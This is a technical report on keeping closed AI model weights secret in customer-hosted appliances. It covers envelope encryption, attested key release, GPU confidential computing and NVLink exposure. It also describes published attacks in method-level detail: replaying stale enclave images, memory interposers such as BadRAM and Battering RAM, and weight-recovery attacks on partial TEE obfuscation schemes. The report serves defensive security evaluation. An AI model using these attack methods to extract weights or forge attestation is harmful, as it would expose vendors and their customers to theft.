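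The weights may get some protection as a side effect, because the encrypted memory holds them as well as the prompts. This should keep the cloud provider from reading the weights while the model runs. But Cohere doesn't advertise this, and its *Encryption & Key Management* covers only keys for customers' data. For the disk, it describes checks that detect changes to the vault's software, but these don't hide the weights. NVIDIA's design for closed models, by contrast, keeps the weights encrypted until the machine passes attestation.

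Many of the models in the encrypted vault are already public, including versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Cohere's *Supported Models* assigns each model a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the service runs only in the United States so far. Cohere's Command A+ model is not on the list. Its 218 billion parameters would need 109 gigabytes even at half a byte each.

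### Why a vendor might accept the risk

Shipping ordinary software should be cheaper for both sides than building a sealed appliance. The customer can use any suitable servers it already owns, and the vendor doesn't have to design an enclosure or run an attestation service. Cohere says in *Private deployments* that setup typically takes less than a day.

The customer also gets more control, because a vendor can't easily switch off a model that runs without contacting the vendor. Some buyers care about this a great deal. Mistral was pitching its new flagship to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

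Another argument is that a model soon loses its value to a thief. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists about fifty deprecated and retired models, including Mistral Medium 3.5, whose version number dates it to April 2026. Some vendors also publish models that a thief might otherwise have stolen. Mistral put Large 4 into public preview in October 2026 and released the weights of an improved version later that month, so anyone who stole the preview model would have had an advantage for a few weeks at most.

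Cohere has done the same with Command A+. Cohere (2026) released the model's weights in May under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. This was a first for the company, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations with first full Apache 2.0*. Cohere's *Command A+* shows that the company still offers the model under commercial agreements, but a customer who copied it out of a private deployment would gain only what is already free. The release did not include the Embed and Rerank models, which Cohere also delivers in containers.

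The miqu leak supports part of this argument. Mistral treated the loss lightly, and the leaked model had a successor, Mistral Large 1.0, by February 2024, judging by its version number. But at four months old, the leaked model was still good enough for strangers to copy, convert and build on. The falling value of old models deters only thieves who care about market value, and this one gave the files away. The contract, whatever its terms, bound the leaker's employer but did not prevent the leak.

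Mistral was also fortunate that the leaked model was one it had built quickly from Meta's published weights, and that it had already moved on to better ones. A company that puts its current flagship on a customer's server, and has no plans to publish it, could lose far more if a single employee leaked it. Delivering a model as ordinary software makes sense when the vendor could tolerate its weights becoming public the next day.

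## Encrypted storage and the release of the key

A vendor that can't tolerate a leak has to encrypt the weights before they leave its premises and then control which machines receive the key. Encrypting the weights is easier than getting the key into a machine without also giving it to the machine's owner.

### Two keys

Vendors commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. Let *W* be the weights, *K*₁ the data key and *K*₂ the key-encryption key. The vendor computes

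*C* = Enc(*K*₁, *W*)

*D* = Enc(*K*₂, *K*₁)

and delivers *C* and *D* together while keeping control of *K*₂. For the 400-gigabyte example model, *C* is about as large as the model itself and *D* takes up a few dozen bytes. Decryption runs in the opposite order: *K*₂ turns *D* back into *K*₁, and *K*₁ turns *C* back into *W*.

Using a second key makes key changes quick, since replacing *K*₂ means re-encrypting a few dozen bytes instead of 400 gigabytes. It also lets the vendor keep *K*₂ permanently inside a key management service (KMS), a system that stores keys and uses them only under set rules. The security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe how to deliver a model this way in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). They point out that a thief would then need permission under the service's policy rather than knowledge of the key.

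They also advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model. This helps less than usual with sealed appliances, because a thief needs only one site's key and encrypted file to get the model. Separate keys do help if the thief has one site's key but can't reach its drives, since that key won't decrypt the copies at other sites.

AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, can process at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a vendor using it has to split the example model's weights into at least six pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a vendor can also exceed a cipher's safe limits by encrypting many models with one key, or the same model many times.

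### Stolen drives and unlocked machines

A technician who walks out with a drive, an intruder who copies the files over the network, or anyone who finds a discarded disk gains nothing from *C* and *D* unless they can also use *K*₂.

Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies self-encrypting drives for Google's connected server. These drives encrypt everything on them with a key stored inside the drive. The parts list also includes a Dell licence that lets the server fetch the keys for unlocking the drives from a separate key manager. Customers must give Google the PSID, a code on the drive's label, for every drive except the boot drives. Anyone with this code can reset the drive, which destroys the data without revealing it. Google doesn't describe a further layer of encryption for the weights, though a confidential virtual machine (CVM) would need one to hide them from the host.

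The same parts list includes Dell's "Keep Your Hard Drive" service, which lets a customer keep a failed drive instead of returning it. This suits a bank with client records on the disk, but it also means Google's customers permanently keep drives that may hold encrypted copies of Gemini. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this risk as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a thief stores the encrypted file until someone steals the key or finds a weakness in the cipher. The model may be worth little after ten years, but the key could leak next year, and the vendor can't recall the file.

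Once a computer unlocks a self-encrypting drive, the drive decrypts data for any software on that computer, so the administrator can copy the files. Envelope encryption has the same weakness if the vendor sends *K*₁ to an ordinary server, because the administrator can read the key in memory. The machine needs the key whenever it loads the model, so the vendor must verify before sending the key that the receiving software will keep both it and the weights from the administrator.

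### Attested key release

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture makes the release of the key depend on attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence for a CVM:

1. The vendor builds and signs a guest image, the operating system and programs that the CVM will run. It encrypts the weights, writes a release policy, and loads the keys and the policy into a KMS on the customer's premises.
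2. The platform operator sets up the firmware and host software, switches the GPUs into confidential mode and starts the CVM from the vendor's image.
3. The verifier sends the CVM a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. A program inside the CVM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU, along with measurements of the guest image, and binds all of it to the nonce. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
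5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values, the measurements that it expects from an approved machine.
6. The key broker, the part of the KMS that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded. It then sends the key into the CVM over a secure channel.
7. The CVM decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the model starts accepting requests.

The customer's host carries these messages, so the vendor has to prevent it from reading the key on the way. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the CVM creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The KMS checks the attestation, uses *K*₂ to recover *K*₁ from *D*, and encrypts *K*₁ with that public key. Only the CVM has the private key needed to decrypt the result, so the host can block the message but can't read it.

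The guest image is normally not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it must not contain any of the vendor's secrets, because a customer could extract them from it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an encrypted image, but the part that starts first must still be readable for the machine to run it.

### The release condition

The verifier and the key broker together apply a rule that fits on one line. Let *c* be the evidence about the CPU and the guest image, *g* the evidence about the GPU, *n* the nonce, *R* the reference values and *P* any other conditions in the policy, such as that the vendor has not disabled the key. Then

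release *K*₁ ⇔ genuine(*c*, *g*) ∧ fresh(*c*, *g*, *n*) ∧ approved(*c*, *g*, *R*) ∧ *P*

where ∧ means "and", so a single failed test blocks the key. Evidence is genuine if its signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates and the makers have not revoked those certificates. Someone who extracts a signing key from a real chip can forge evidence that passes this test.

Without the nonce, a customer could record the evidence from a proper start and send it again after changing the software. The temporary key pair would limit the damage, because the KMS would encrypt *K*₁ for a CVM that may no longer exist. But a customer who extracted that CVM's private key could keep using it indefinitely. A fresh nonce for every request makes the old evidence useless.

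A verifier with no reference values could not tell the vendor's software from a program that a customer wrote to save the key to disk. The CPU signs an accurate report about any software, so the signature and the nonce would be correct in both cases. In NVIDIA's design, attestation fails if a reference value is missing or expired. This protects the weights, but the model doesn't start and the customer's machine sits idle.

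Whoever can add entries to *R* can therefore obtain the weights, and NVIDIA's documents differ on who adds them. NVIDIA assigns the reference values to a "key-release authority" separate from the platform operator, but in its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many servers), the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the values together. In a customer's own building, the platform operator may be the adversary, so a vendor following that version should insist on approving every entry itself.

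The GPU evidence matters because the weights spend most of their time in the GPU. If the verifier checked only the CPU, a customer could leave the GPU in its ordinary mode, and a sound CVM would still send it the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention memory dumps and other debugging features as ways around the protection on an accelerator, and confidential mode has to switch these off.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends causing failures on purpose with a harmless sample key before the real one goes in. The tester starts an unapproved image, changes the number of virtual processors, takes a GPU out of confidential mode and lets a certificate expire. Each time, the confidential virtual machine (CVM) should fail to get the key. These tests show a vendor whether the machine catches anticipated mistakes, but not how it would withstand a clever attacker.

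### Where the key service runs

The release condition protects the weights only if the customer can't change the key management service (KMS) that applies it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run a KMS.

The most convenient place to keep the key is the cloud provider's own key management service (KMS), in an account belonging to the model's owner. Anyone who takes over the administrator's account can edit the policy to give themselves access and then decrypt the weights. The provider could also access the keys. This option has little to do with a sealed appliance, but any KMS is vulnerable to the same kind of policy edit.

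A machine owned by the vendor is the natural choice for a connected appliance, because the customer has no physical access to it. The vendor has to secure the connection and write software that checks attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging engineering task. An error in checking signatures could let an attacker substitute a malicious image. Google probably uses a similar arrangement for its connected server, since Google Cloud lists an attestation service and model downloads among the traffic that customers must let through their firewalls to Google.

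The remaining option is to run the KMS inside a trusted execution environment, so the key never exists in readable form outside protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. But some CVMs have no protected storage that survives a restart. One workaround is to keep the KMS running permanently with the keys in its encrypted memory, though a power cut would then erase them.

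Fortanix, an American data security company, sells one implementation of the key service. Fortanix (2025) announced a platform with NVIDIA for customers' premises, in which a hardware security module (HSM) controls the release of keys. Its Confidential Computing Manager handles attestation, and its Data Security Manager stores and releases the keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* calls this "one validated implementation, not the architecture itself", and says other key managers could do the same job. NVIDIA's published validation used a Dell XE7745 server with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. NVIDIA's design also supports the chips in Google's connected server, but that validation was not a test of Gemini's hardware.

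### A site with no connection

At an air-gapped site, the key service, like the verifier, has to be in the customer's building, at least while the model starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about this arrangement because anyone other than the model's owner who controls a key service protected only by software policies can technically decrypt the weights.

NVIDIA's design divides control between the model provider and the customer. In the Fortanix implementation, the provider controls the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. NVIDIA leaves the exact assignment to each deployment. That flexibility is a weak point, because NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If the customer's own staff administer key release, the customer can approve its own image and receive the key through the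 normal release process.

The vendor could send its own staff to make every change, or deliver the service with a policy that accepts only changes signed with a key kept at the vendor's offices. Signed changes are more practical at a remote or secret site. They work only if the customer can't replace the software that checks the signature, so the vendor needs hardware that enforces the policy, either an HSM or another attested CVM.

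NVIDIA says Fortanix's attestation and policy services can run on regular CPU capacity, which may be enough for a vendor worried about outsiders. But if the verifier is an ordinary program on a server the customer administers, the customer could replace it with one that approves everything, and even an excellent HSM would then release the key. A vendor should therefore ask which hardware protects the verifier as well as which hardware holds the key.

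The verifier also needs current firmware reference values and lists of revoked certificates from the chip makers. For GPUs, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a service that runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of both. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. At a fully air-gapped site, someone has to carry the updates in by hand.

If researchers find a flaw in an approved guest image, the vendor can withdraw it, but the image's signature remains valid. A local verifier that hasn't received notice of the withdrawal will still accept the image, so an adversary would prefer not to bring that notice into the building. The attacker can then start the old image, let it receive the key, and break in through the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave."

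The vendor can make the verifier's data expire. With a 30-day limit, a customer who refused updates could start the flawed image for at most 30 days after last importing new data, if the verifier has a clock the customer can't turn back. A shorter limit protects the weights better but requires more deliveries, and an honest customer who misses one can't restart the model. Expiry doesn't stop a CVM that is already running with the key, unless it has to attest again.

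For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. At an air-gapped site, a vendor's technician could bring the KMS in a portable device, start the model and take the device away. The customer would then have no KMS to attack for most of the year. But the customer would have to wait for a visit after every restart, which few hospitals or ministries would accept for a system they depend on.

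### Whether the model exists only in memory

Cirrascale's publicity implies that its Gemini appliance leaves no copy of the model on disk. VentureBeat reported that the model "resides entirely in volatile memory", which loses its contents without power, and quoted Driggers, the chief executive, as saying "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone". Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) also reported that the machine holds the model in memory, not on a hard drive.

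The six drives that Google Cloud lists for CVM data in its connected server can hold 92 terabytes in total, enough for 230 copies of the 400-gigabyte example model.

The two descriptions are compatible if the drives contain only encrypted weights. The readable model would exist only in memory and would be lost when the power went off, while *C* and *D* stayed on disk. NVIDIA's reference design works this way. Its validation machine has local drives for encrypted model files, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies tmpfs, a file system held in memory, for temporary model files. Driggers's remark about the power would be accurate for such a machine, but the statement that no drive stores the model would be true only of the readable model.

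A machine could also store no copy of the weights and instead download them into memory after every restart. The connected server has 2 terabytes of main memory besides the memory on its GPUs, so the example model would fit easily. Over the one-gigabit connection that Google requires as a minimum, the download would take nearly an hour.

Reloading the model after every power cut is tolerable for a connected machine but not for an air-gapped one. Driggers told VentureBeat that loading a new version of Gemini requires a private connection to Google or, for customers who can never connect, a replacement server. If no drive held the model, those customers would need a replacement server after every power cut. The air-gapped appliance more likely has an encrypted copy on its drives and some way of getting the key on site. A buyer can find out by asking whether the machine restarts by itself after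 a power failure with no network cable attached. If it does, both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them are in the building.

Driggers also said that when Cirrascale replaces a server, it purges all data from the old one. The purge may be meant for customers' saved prompts, but it suggests that some data stays on the machine when the power is off.

Cirrascale's appliance may be the same machine as Google's connected server, in which case it has the six drives, or it may be the newer XE9780 that Dell promotes for Gemini. Cirrascale says only that it uses specialised hardware from partners such as Dell.

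Whether an appliance stores the weights on disk or holds them only in volatile memory matters less for their security than the publicity suggests. A customer can record an encrypted download as it crosses its own network, so empty drives don't stop anyone from collecting encrypted weights to attack later. Volatile memory mainly protects against a thief who takes the machine away switched off, and good disk encryption does the same if the key isn't kept in the machine. Neither defends against an attacker who leaves the machine on to get the readable weights.

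## Encrypted memory while the model runs

Once the CVM has decrypted the weights, the hardware has to keep them secret. The weights pass through the server's main memory and cross the PCIe link (the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards) into the memory of the GPUs. If the model is too big for one GPU, the GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster connection. Whether the data is encrypted depends on where it is along this path and on whether the GPUs are Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, or its successor, Blackwell.

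| Place | Encrypted? | What protects the data |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Yes | The vendor's encryption; the CVM gets the key after attestation |
| CVM's main memory | Yes | AES-XTS, in the CPU's memory controller |
| Transfer buffer and PCIe link | Yes | AES-GCM, which varies with every message |
| GPU memory, H100 and H200 | No | Firewalls on the chip, and the package around chip and memory |
| GPU memory, RTX PRO 6000 | Yes | Encryption between the GPU and its separate memory chips |
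| Links between GPUs, Hopper | No | The difficulty of tapping them |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Yes | Encryption hardware in NVLink |
| Compute cores | No | The chip itself |

### Main memory

Each CVM gets its own temporary key, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts what the CVM writes to main memory and decrypts what it reads back. The usual method is AES-XTS, which cryptographers developed for disks. It works on blocks of 16 bytes. Let *m* be a block of data, *a* its address, and *k* and *k*′ two secret keys. The controller computes a mask *t* from the address and applies it before and after encryption:

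*t* = Enc(*k*′, *a*)

*x* = Enc(*k*, *m* ⊕ *t*) ⊕ *t*

Here *x* is the encrypted block, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. (The full standard saves time by deriving the masks of neighbouring blocks from a single encrypted value.)

Because the mask depends on the address, identical blocks at different addresses produce different ciphertext. But the encryption doesn't vary over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the CVM restarts with a new key. Someone who records the memory traffic can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one.

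This reveals little about the weights directly, because the CVM writes them once and then only reads them. But the programs in the CVM also handle secret keys, and the values they work with change constantly, in patterns that an attacker may be able to match.

Server memory also lacks two protections that early trusted execution environments had. Intel's original SGX, on PCs, kept a short authentication code for each 64-byte line of protected memory to show whether anyone had altered the line. It also kept a counter that went up with every write, which exposed replays, in which an attacker puts back an old line together with its old, valid code. Intel arranged the counters in a tree with its root inside the processor to keep attackers from replaying the counters too.

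That was manageable for a protected region of 128 megabytes. For the 2 terabytes in Google's connected server, codes and counters of eight bytes each would need another half terabyte. A tree with eight branches at each level would be about twelve levels high, so reading one line could mean fetching and checking several others. When Intel brought SGX to large servers in 2021, it switched to AES-XTS and dropped the tree, which let it protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor.

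Intel's TDX can still store a 28-bit code with each line of memory, which catches nearly all alterations but no replays. AMD's CVM technology, SEV-SNP, instead tracks which virtual machine owns each page of memory and stops the host's software from writing to pages it doesn't own. For this reason, the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older version. Ownership checks don't protect against a device wired into the memory itself.

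Integrity matters to the vendor as well as to customers who worry about wrong answers. An attacker who can restore old memory contents may be able to change what the CVM's software does, and that software can read the weights.

### The transfer to the GPU

The CPU doesn't let the GPU read a CVM's private memory, so the weights have to go through a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the host can read. When the CVM starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it and the GPU use a key exchange to agree on a secret that an eavesdropper can't reconstruct, and derive session keys from it. The driver encrypts a portion of the weights with AES-GCM and places it in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. On an H100, the copy engines alone use 32 session keys, because each of the eight engines has separate keys for each direction and for two levels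 of software.

AES-GCM combines the key with a 96-bit number that changes for every message, so the same data sent twice produces different ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur call identical ciphertext for identical messages "unacceptable" because an attacker could learn from the repetition. Yet encrypted main memory has much the same weakness when identical data is written to the same address. A memory controller would need a counter for every line to avoid this, whereas each end of a link needs only one. The link's counters also prevent replays, because the receiver decrypts with its own current count and an old message does not decrypt correctly.

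The encryption protects the contents of the messages but not all of their metadata. Gu and colleagues found readable headers in the queues between the driver and the GPU, and could infer some types of command from them. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones. A later paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, warns that unprotected signals could let an attacker interfere with some operations, although signatures should stop the GPU from running altered commands. These leaks show an attacker on the host some of what the GPU is doing, but none exposed a model's weights. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

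Blackwell GPUs have hardware that could encrypt the PCIe link directly, which would make the buffer unnecessary. But Gu and colleagues reported that both generations still used buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

### Inside the GPU

Gu and colleagues state explicitly that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. The GPU relies solely on access control, and the weights sit in its memory in readable form. The white paper could suggest otherwise, since it mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories".

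The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU, as Nertney (2023) notes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. The wires between the memory and the GPU don't run across the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. To reach them, an attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues think would very likely ruin the chip. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU compute at full speed.

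Software attacks take far fewer resources, and the firewalls are meant to stop them. In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90 percent, as a "compute protected region". The host can't read or write this region over PCIe. The compute engines can't write outside it once they have worked with data inside it, and when a copy engine moves data out, it encrypts the data first.

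The host could also try reading the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that set how the chip behaves. Gu and colleagues tested this with a program that read all 16 megabytes of the address range the host uses to reach them, four bytes at a time. On an H100 in ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 0.02 percent did, or 1,042 locations, and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 locations do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they have to stay readable.

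Confidential mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, but the GPU reports that mode in its attestation, so a careful verifier would withhold the key. When someone resets the GPU to change modes, the firmware locks the memory until it has wiped the old contents.

The RTX PRO 6000, the Blackwell card in NVIDIA's validated server for closed models, has its memory chips outside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that the card encrypts traffic to and from them. NVIDIA mentions no such encryption in the same notes for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM. The B200 and the similar B300 therefore most likely also leave their memory unencrypted and rely on the package to protect it.

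### Several GPUs at once

The 400-gigabyte example model needs at least three H200s, or four if only 90 percent of each GPU's memory is protected. Each GPU usually receives its share of the weights over the encrypted PCIe link and keeps it. The GPUs send each other intermediate results over NVLink while they work on a prompt.

Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's confidential mode for running several Hopper GPUs together, leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. NVIDIA said it removed the encryption "to improve performance".

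A thief who tapped NVLink would therefore see mostly intermediate results rather than weights, unless the software loads the weights onto one GPU and passes them to the others. Intermediate results are still far more useful for copying a model than its final answers. A thief who recorded enough independent examples of the inputs *X* and outputs *Y* of a single multiplication *Y* = *XW* could solve for the weights *W* with ordinary algebra. Reconstructing the weights of a real model would be considerably harder, because it performs several operations between one exchange and the next, some of them non-linear.

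On NVIDIA's developer forum, in a thread titled *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise this data. The answer, apparently from NVIDIA's staff, was "That is correct", followed by three reasons why it would be difficult:

- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an instrument that can record and decode its signals.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert one.
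- The tap might disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or corrupt data, and the user might notice.

The third reason holds only if the user is the victim. The user of a sealed appliance may be the attacker, who would carry on despite the slowdown. Having to modify the board is also less of an obstacle for someone who owns the server and can take it out of service. The lack of instruments is a better defence, at least against customers without a good electronics laboratory. The answer described the design as an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

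Blackwell avoids the trade-off because its NVLink has encryption hardware that runs at or near full speed, according to another forum thread (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). The software took longer, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still supported only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. By 2026 NVIDIA was advertising encrypted links among up to eight B200s or B300s, and a user in the same thread had confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590.

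### What this implies for an eight-H200 server

Google doesn't say which confidential mode, if any, the eight H200s in its connected server use. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, giving one virtual machine several Hopper GPUs on this type of board requires Protected PCIe. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software list no other multi-GPU option for the H200. So if Gemini runs across several GPUs in one CVM with NVIDIA's protection switched on, the traffic between those GPUs is most likely unencrypted. This is an inference from NVIDIA's documents.

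Google could avoid the problem by giving each GPU its own CVM, which NVIDIA's software has allowed since August 2025. Nothing would then need to cross NVLink, but each copy of the model and the text it is processing would have to fit into about 127 gigabytes (90 percent of an H200's memory). A Flash model, the only kind Google documents for this server, might fit.

Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the CVM is running, which matters for a machine that runs for months. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext over time and try to break it, and advises restarting the CVM to get new keys. This is a minor worry for the weights, because they normally cross the PCIe link only when the model loads. Most later traffic is prompts and answers, which already belong to the customer.

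### The cost in speed

Encryption slows the movement of data but not the arithmetic, because the GPU computes on unencrypted weights in its own memory. In 2026 NVIDIA measured the effect on a B300 server running the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0 percent when the server handled four requests at a time and by 7.5 percent when it handled 128. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss was between 1.0 and 3.6 percent.

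NVIDIA's headline figure is 98 percent of normal performance, but the average over all fourteen combinations is closer to 96 percent. NVIDIA also recorded the wait before the first token of an answer, which users notice, but its published table omits the results.

The slowdown can be far greater if data has to keep crossing the PCIe link. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an independent study on the H100, found that throughput fell by up to 52.8 percent for OPT-30B and 88.2 percent for OPT-66B, two older open models from Meta. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-66B takes up 132 gigabytes, more than the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the server had to keep moving weights in from main memory. OPT-30B takes up 60 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the text it is processing.

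These results are compatible with NVIDIA's. Early software for the H100 could move only about 4 gigabytes of encrypted data per second, because the CPU had to do the encryption. At that rate the example model would take 100 seconds to load, which is acceptable once after a restart but far too slow if the server has to repeat it for every few tokens. A vendor should therefore choose a model that fits entirely in the appliance's GPUs, with enough memory left over for the longest texts customers will send.

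### Protecting only part of a model

Many machines have a CPU with a TEE but a GPU without one. Running the whole model inside the CPU's TEE is safe but very slow. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) put the delay at 112 times that of an unprotected model, compared with 1.49 times for a scheme that protected only part of the model.

In these lower-overhead schemes, the TEE holds a secret key and does the light operations, while the GPU does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. For example, the TEE might shuffle the columns of a weight matrix *W* and rescale each one. The GPU multiplies the input by the disguised matrix and returns outputs that are shuffled and rescaled in the same way. The TEE then undoes both changes, which takes very little computation, so the GPU still does nearly all the work.

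Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that such disguises are weak when the vendor has built its model from a public one. Each column can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling changes the arrow's place in the list and rescaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction, and fine-tuning barely does. The attacker can therefore match each disguised arrow to the public arrow with the closest direction, then estimate the lengths from a small amount of data obtained by querying the model. The attack was tested against five schemes on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, which are small by current standards. It recovered the weights with over 98 percent accuracy and worked nearly as well as if they had been unprotected.

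The same researchers proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which also turns the arrows. For a column *wᵢ*, the GPU receives

*pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are secret numbers and *v* is a secret vector that all the columns share. They argued that removing the disguise would be as hard as "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers trust enough to build encryption on.

A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke the scheme in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The scheme's security argument rewrote the task of recovering the weights to look like the hard problem, but didn't show that someone who could recover the weights could also solve that problem. Because every column contains a multiple of the shared vector *v*, an attacker can use a standard matrix technique to estimate the vector's direction and remove it, then match the columns to the public model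 again. The attack matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns without querying the protected model. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to more than 99 percent of test inputs.

Using more shared vectors strengthens the defense somewhat. With 512 of them, the attack still matched 99.98 percent of the columns in one BERT model, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original on only 48 percent of inputs. However, more vectors also require the TEE to store and compute more, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

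Both attacks need a public relative of the secret model, so a company that trained its flagship from scratch and never published a version of it could reasonably say that they don't apply. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on one family of schemes that doesn't need a public relative. In these schemes, the TEE adds random noise to the data before sending it to the GPU, then subtracts the noise's effect from the result. Computing the effect of fresh noise each time would take the TEE about as much work as the multiplication it offloads to the GPU, so it prepares a small set of noise vectors in advance and mixes them in new proportions for each request.

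The noise stays within the few dimensions that the prepared vectors span, however the TEE mixes them. An attacker who watches enough requests can work out those dimensions, cancel the noise and recover the secret shuffling. Saini and colleagues needed about six minutes for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. It works even if the TEE itself is perfect, so better hardware wouldn't prevent it.

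Researchers are still proposing fixes. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues judge that existing schemes sacrifice either speed or security, and they propose one meant to provide both. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a general attack on a family of obfuscation schemes, along with two new schemes designed to resist it. Given how quickly ArrowCloak was broken, a vendor would be wise to let others attack a new scheme for a few years before trusting it with a valuable model.

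Partial protection may still be worth having on phones, cars and older servers, where the alternative is often no protection, but it makes little sense for a new sealed appliance. Even Xiong's fast scheme increases response time by about 50%, while NVIDIA's confidential mode has an overhead of a few percent and doesn't give the host any version of the weights to unscramble.

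## Physical attacks on encrypted memory

AES-XTS, the encryption that protects a server's main memory, produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers showed how cheaply someone with physical access to a server can exploit weaknesses in this protection. Most used a memory interposer, a device placed between the processor and memory that records or alters the traffic between them. None stole a commercial AI model, but several extracted the secret keys that a server uses to prove what software it is running. A vendor relies on that proof when it releases the key to its weights.

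### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), made public in December 2024, described an attack that needed no interposer. When a server starts, each memory module reports its size to the processor. The attack used a module that reported more memory than it had, so two addresses led to the same physical location. The ownership checks in AMD's SEV-SNP guarded only one of them. Through the other, an attacker could change a confidential virtual machine's memory or restore its old contents.

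The BadRAM attack on AMD processors used equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. Creative Collaboration's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* (2024) reported that a server administrator could carry out the attack in minutes, in some cases with software alone. An altered virtual machine could then pass attestation as if it were the original. A customer with a vulnerable AMD appliance could therefore have started modified software and still received the key to the weights.

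Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX withstood the BadRAM attack. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' own account of the attack, explains that Intel's firmware checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and that the memory also records which addresses are protected. AMD responded by adding its own start-up check.

Such a check runs only once, so members of the same team built an interposer that creates the duplicate addresses after the machine has started. They disclosed the attack, Battering RAM, in autumn 2025. The device costs $50, according to their summary for a conference talk, reposted by cysecstream (2026). A professor at KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind much of the work, said that an attacker needs only "limited physical access" to the server's motherboard. The team gained access to memory protected by SGX and AMD's SEV, and extracted SGX's provisioning key, one of the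 secrets on which Intel's attestation depends. They also published all the technical information needed to build the device, SecurityWeek reported, so later attackers don't have to design their own.

Battering RAM works only with DDR4, the older generation of server memory, while servers with TDX use DDR5. TDX's optional 28-bit integrity code should also catch simple versions of this tampering, because the code is stored in the memory's error-correction bits, which such a device can't replay. But the code only detects changes, so it doesn't protect against a device that reads memory traffic without altering it.

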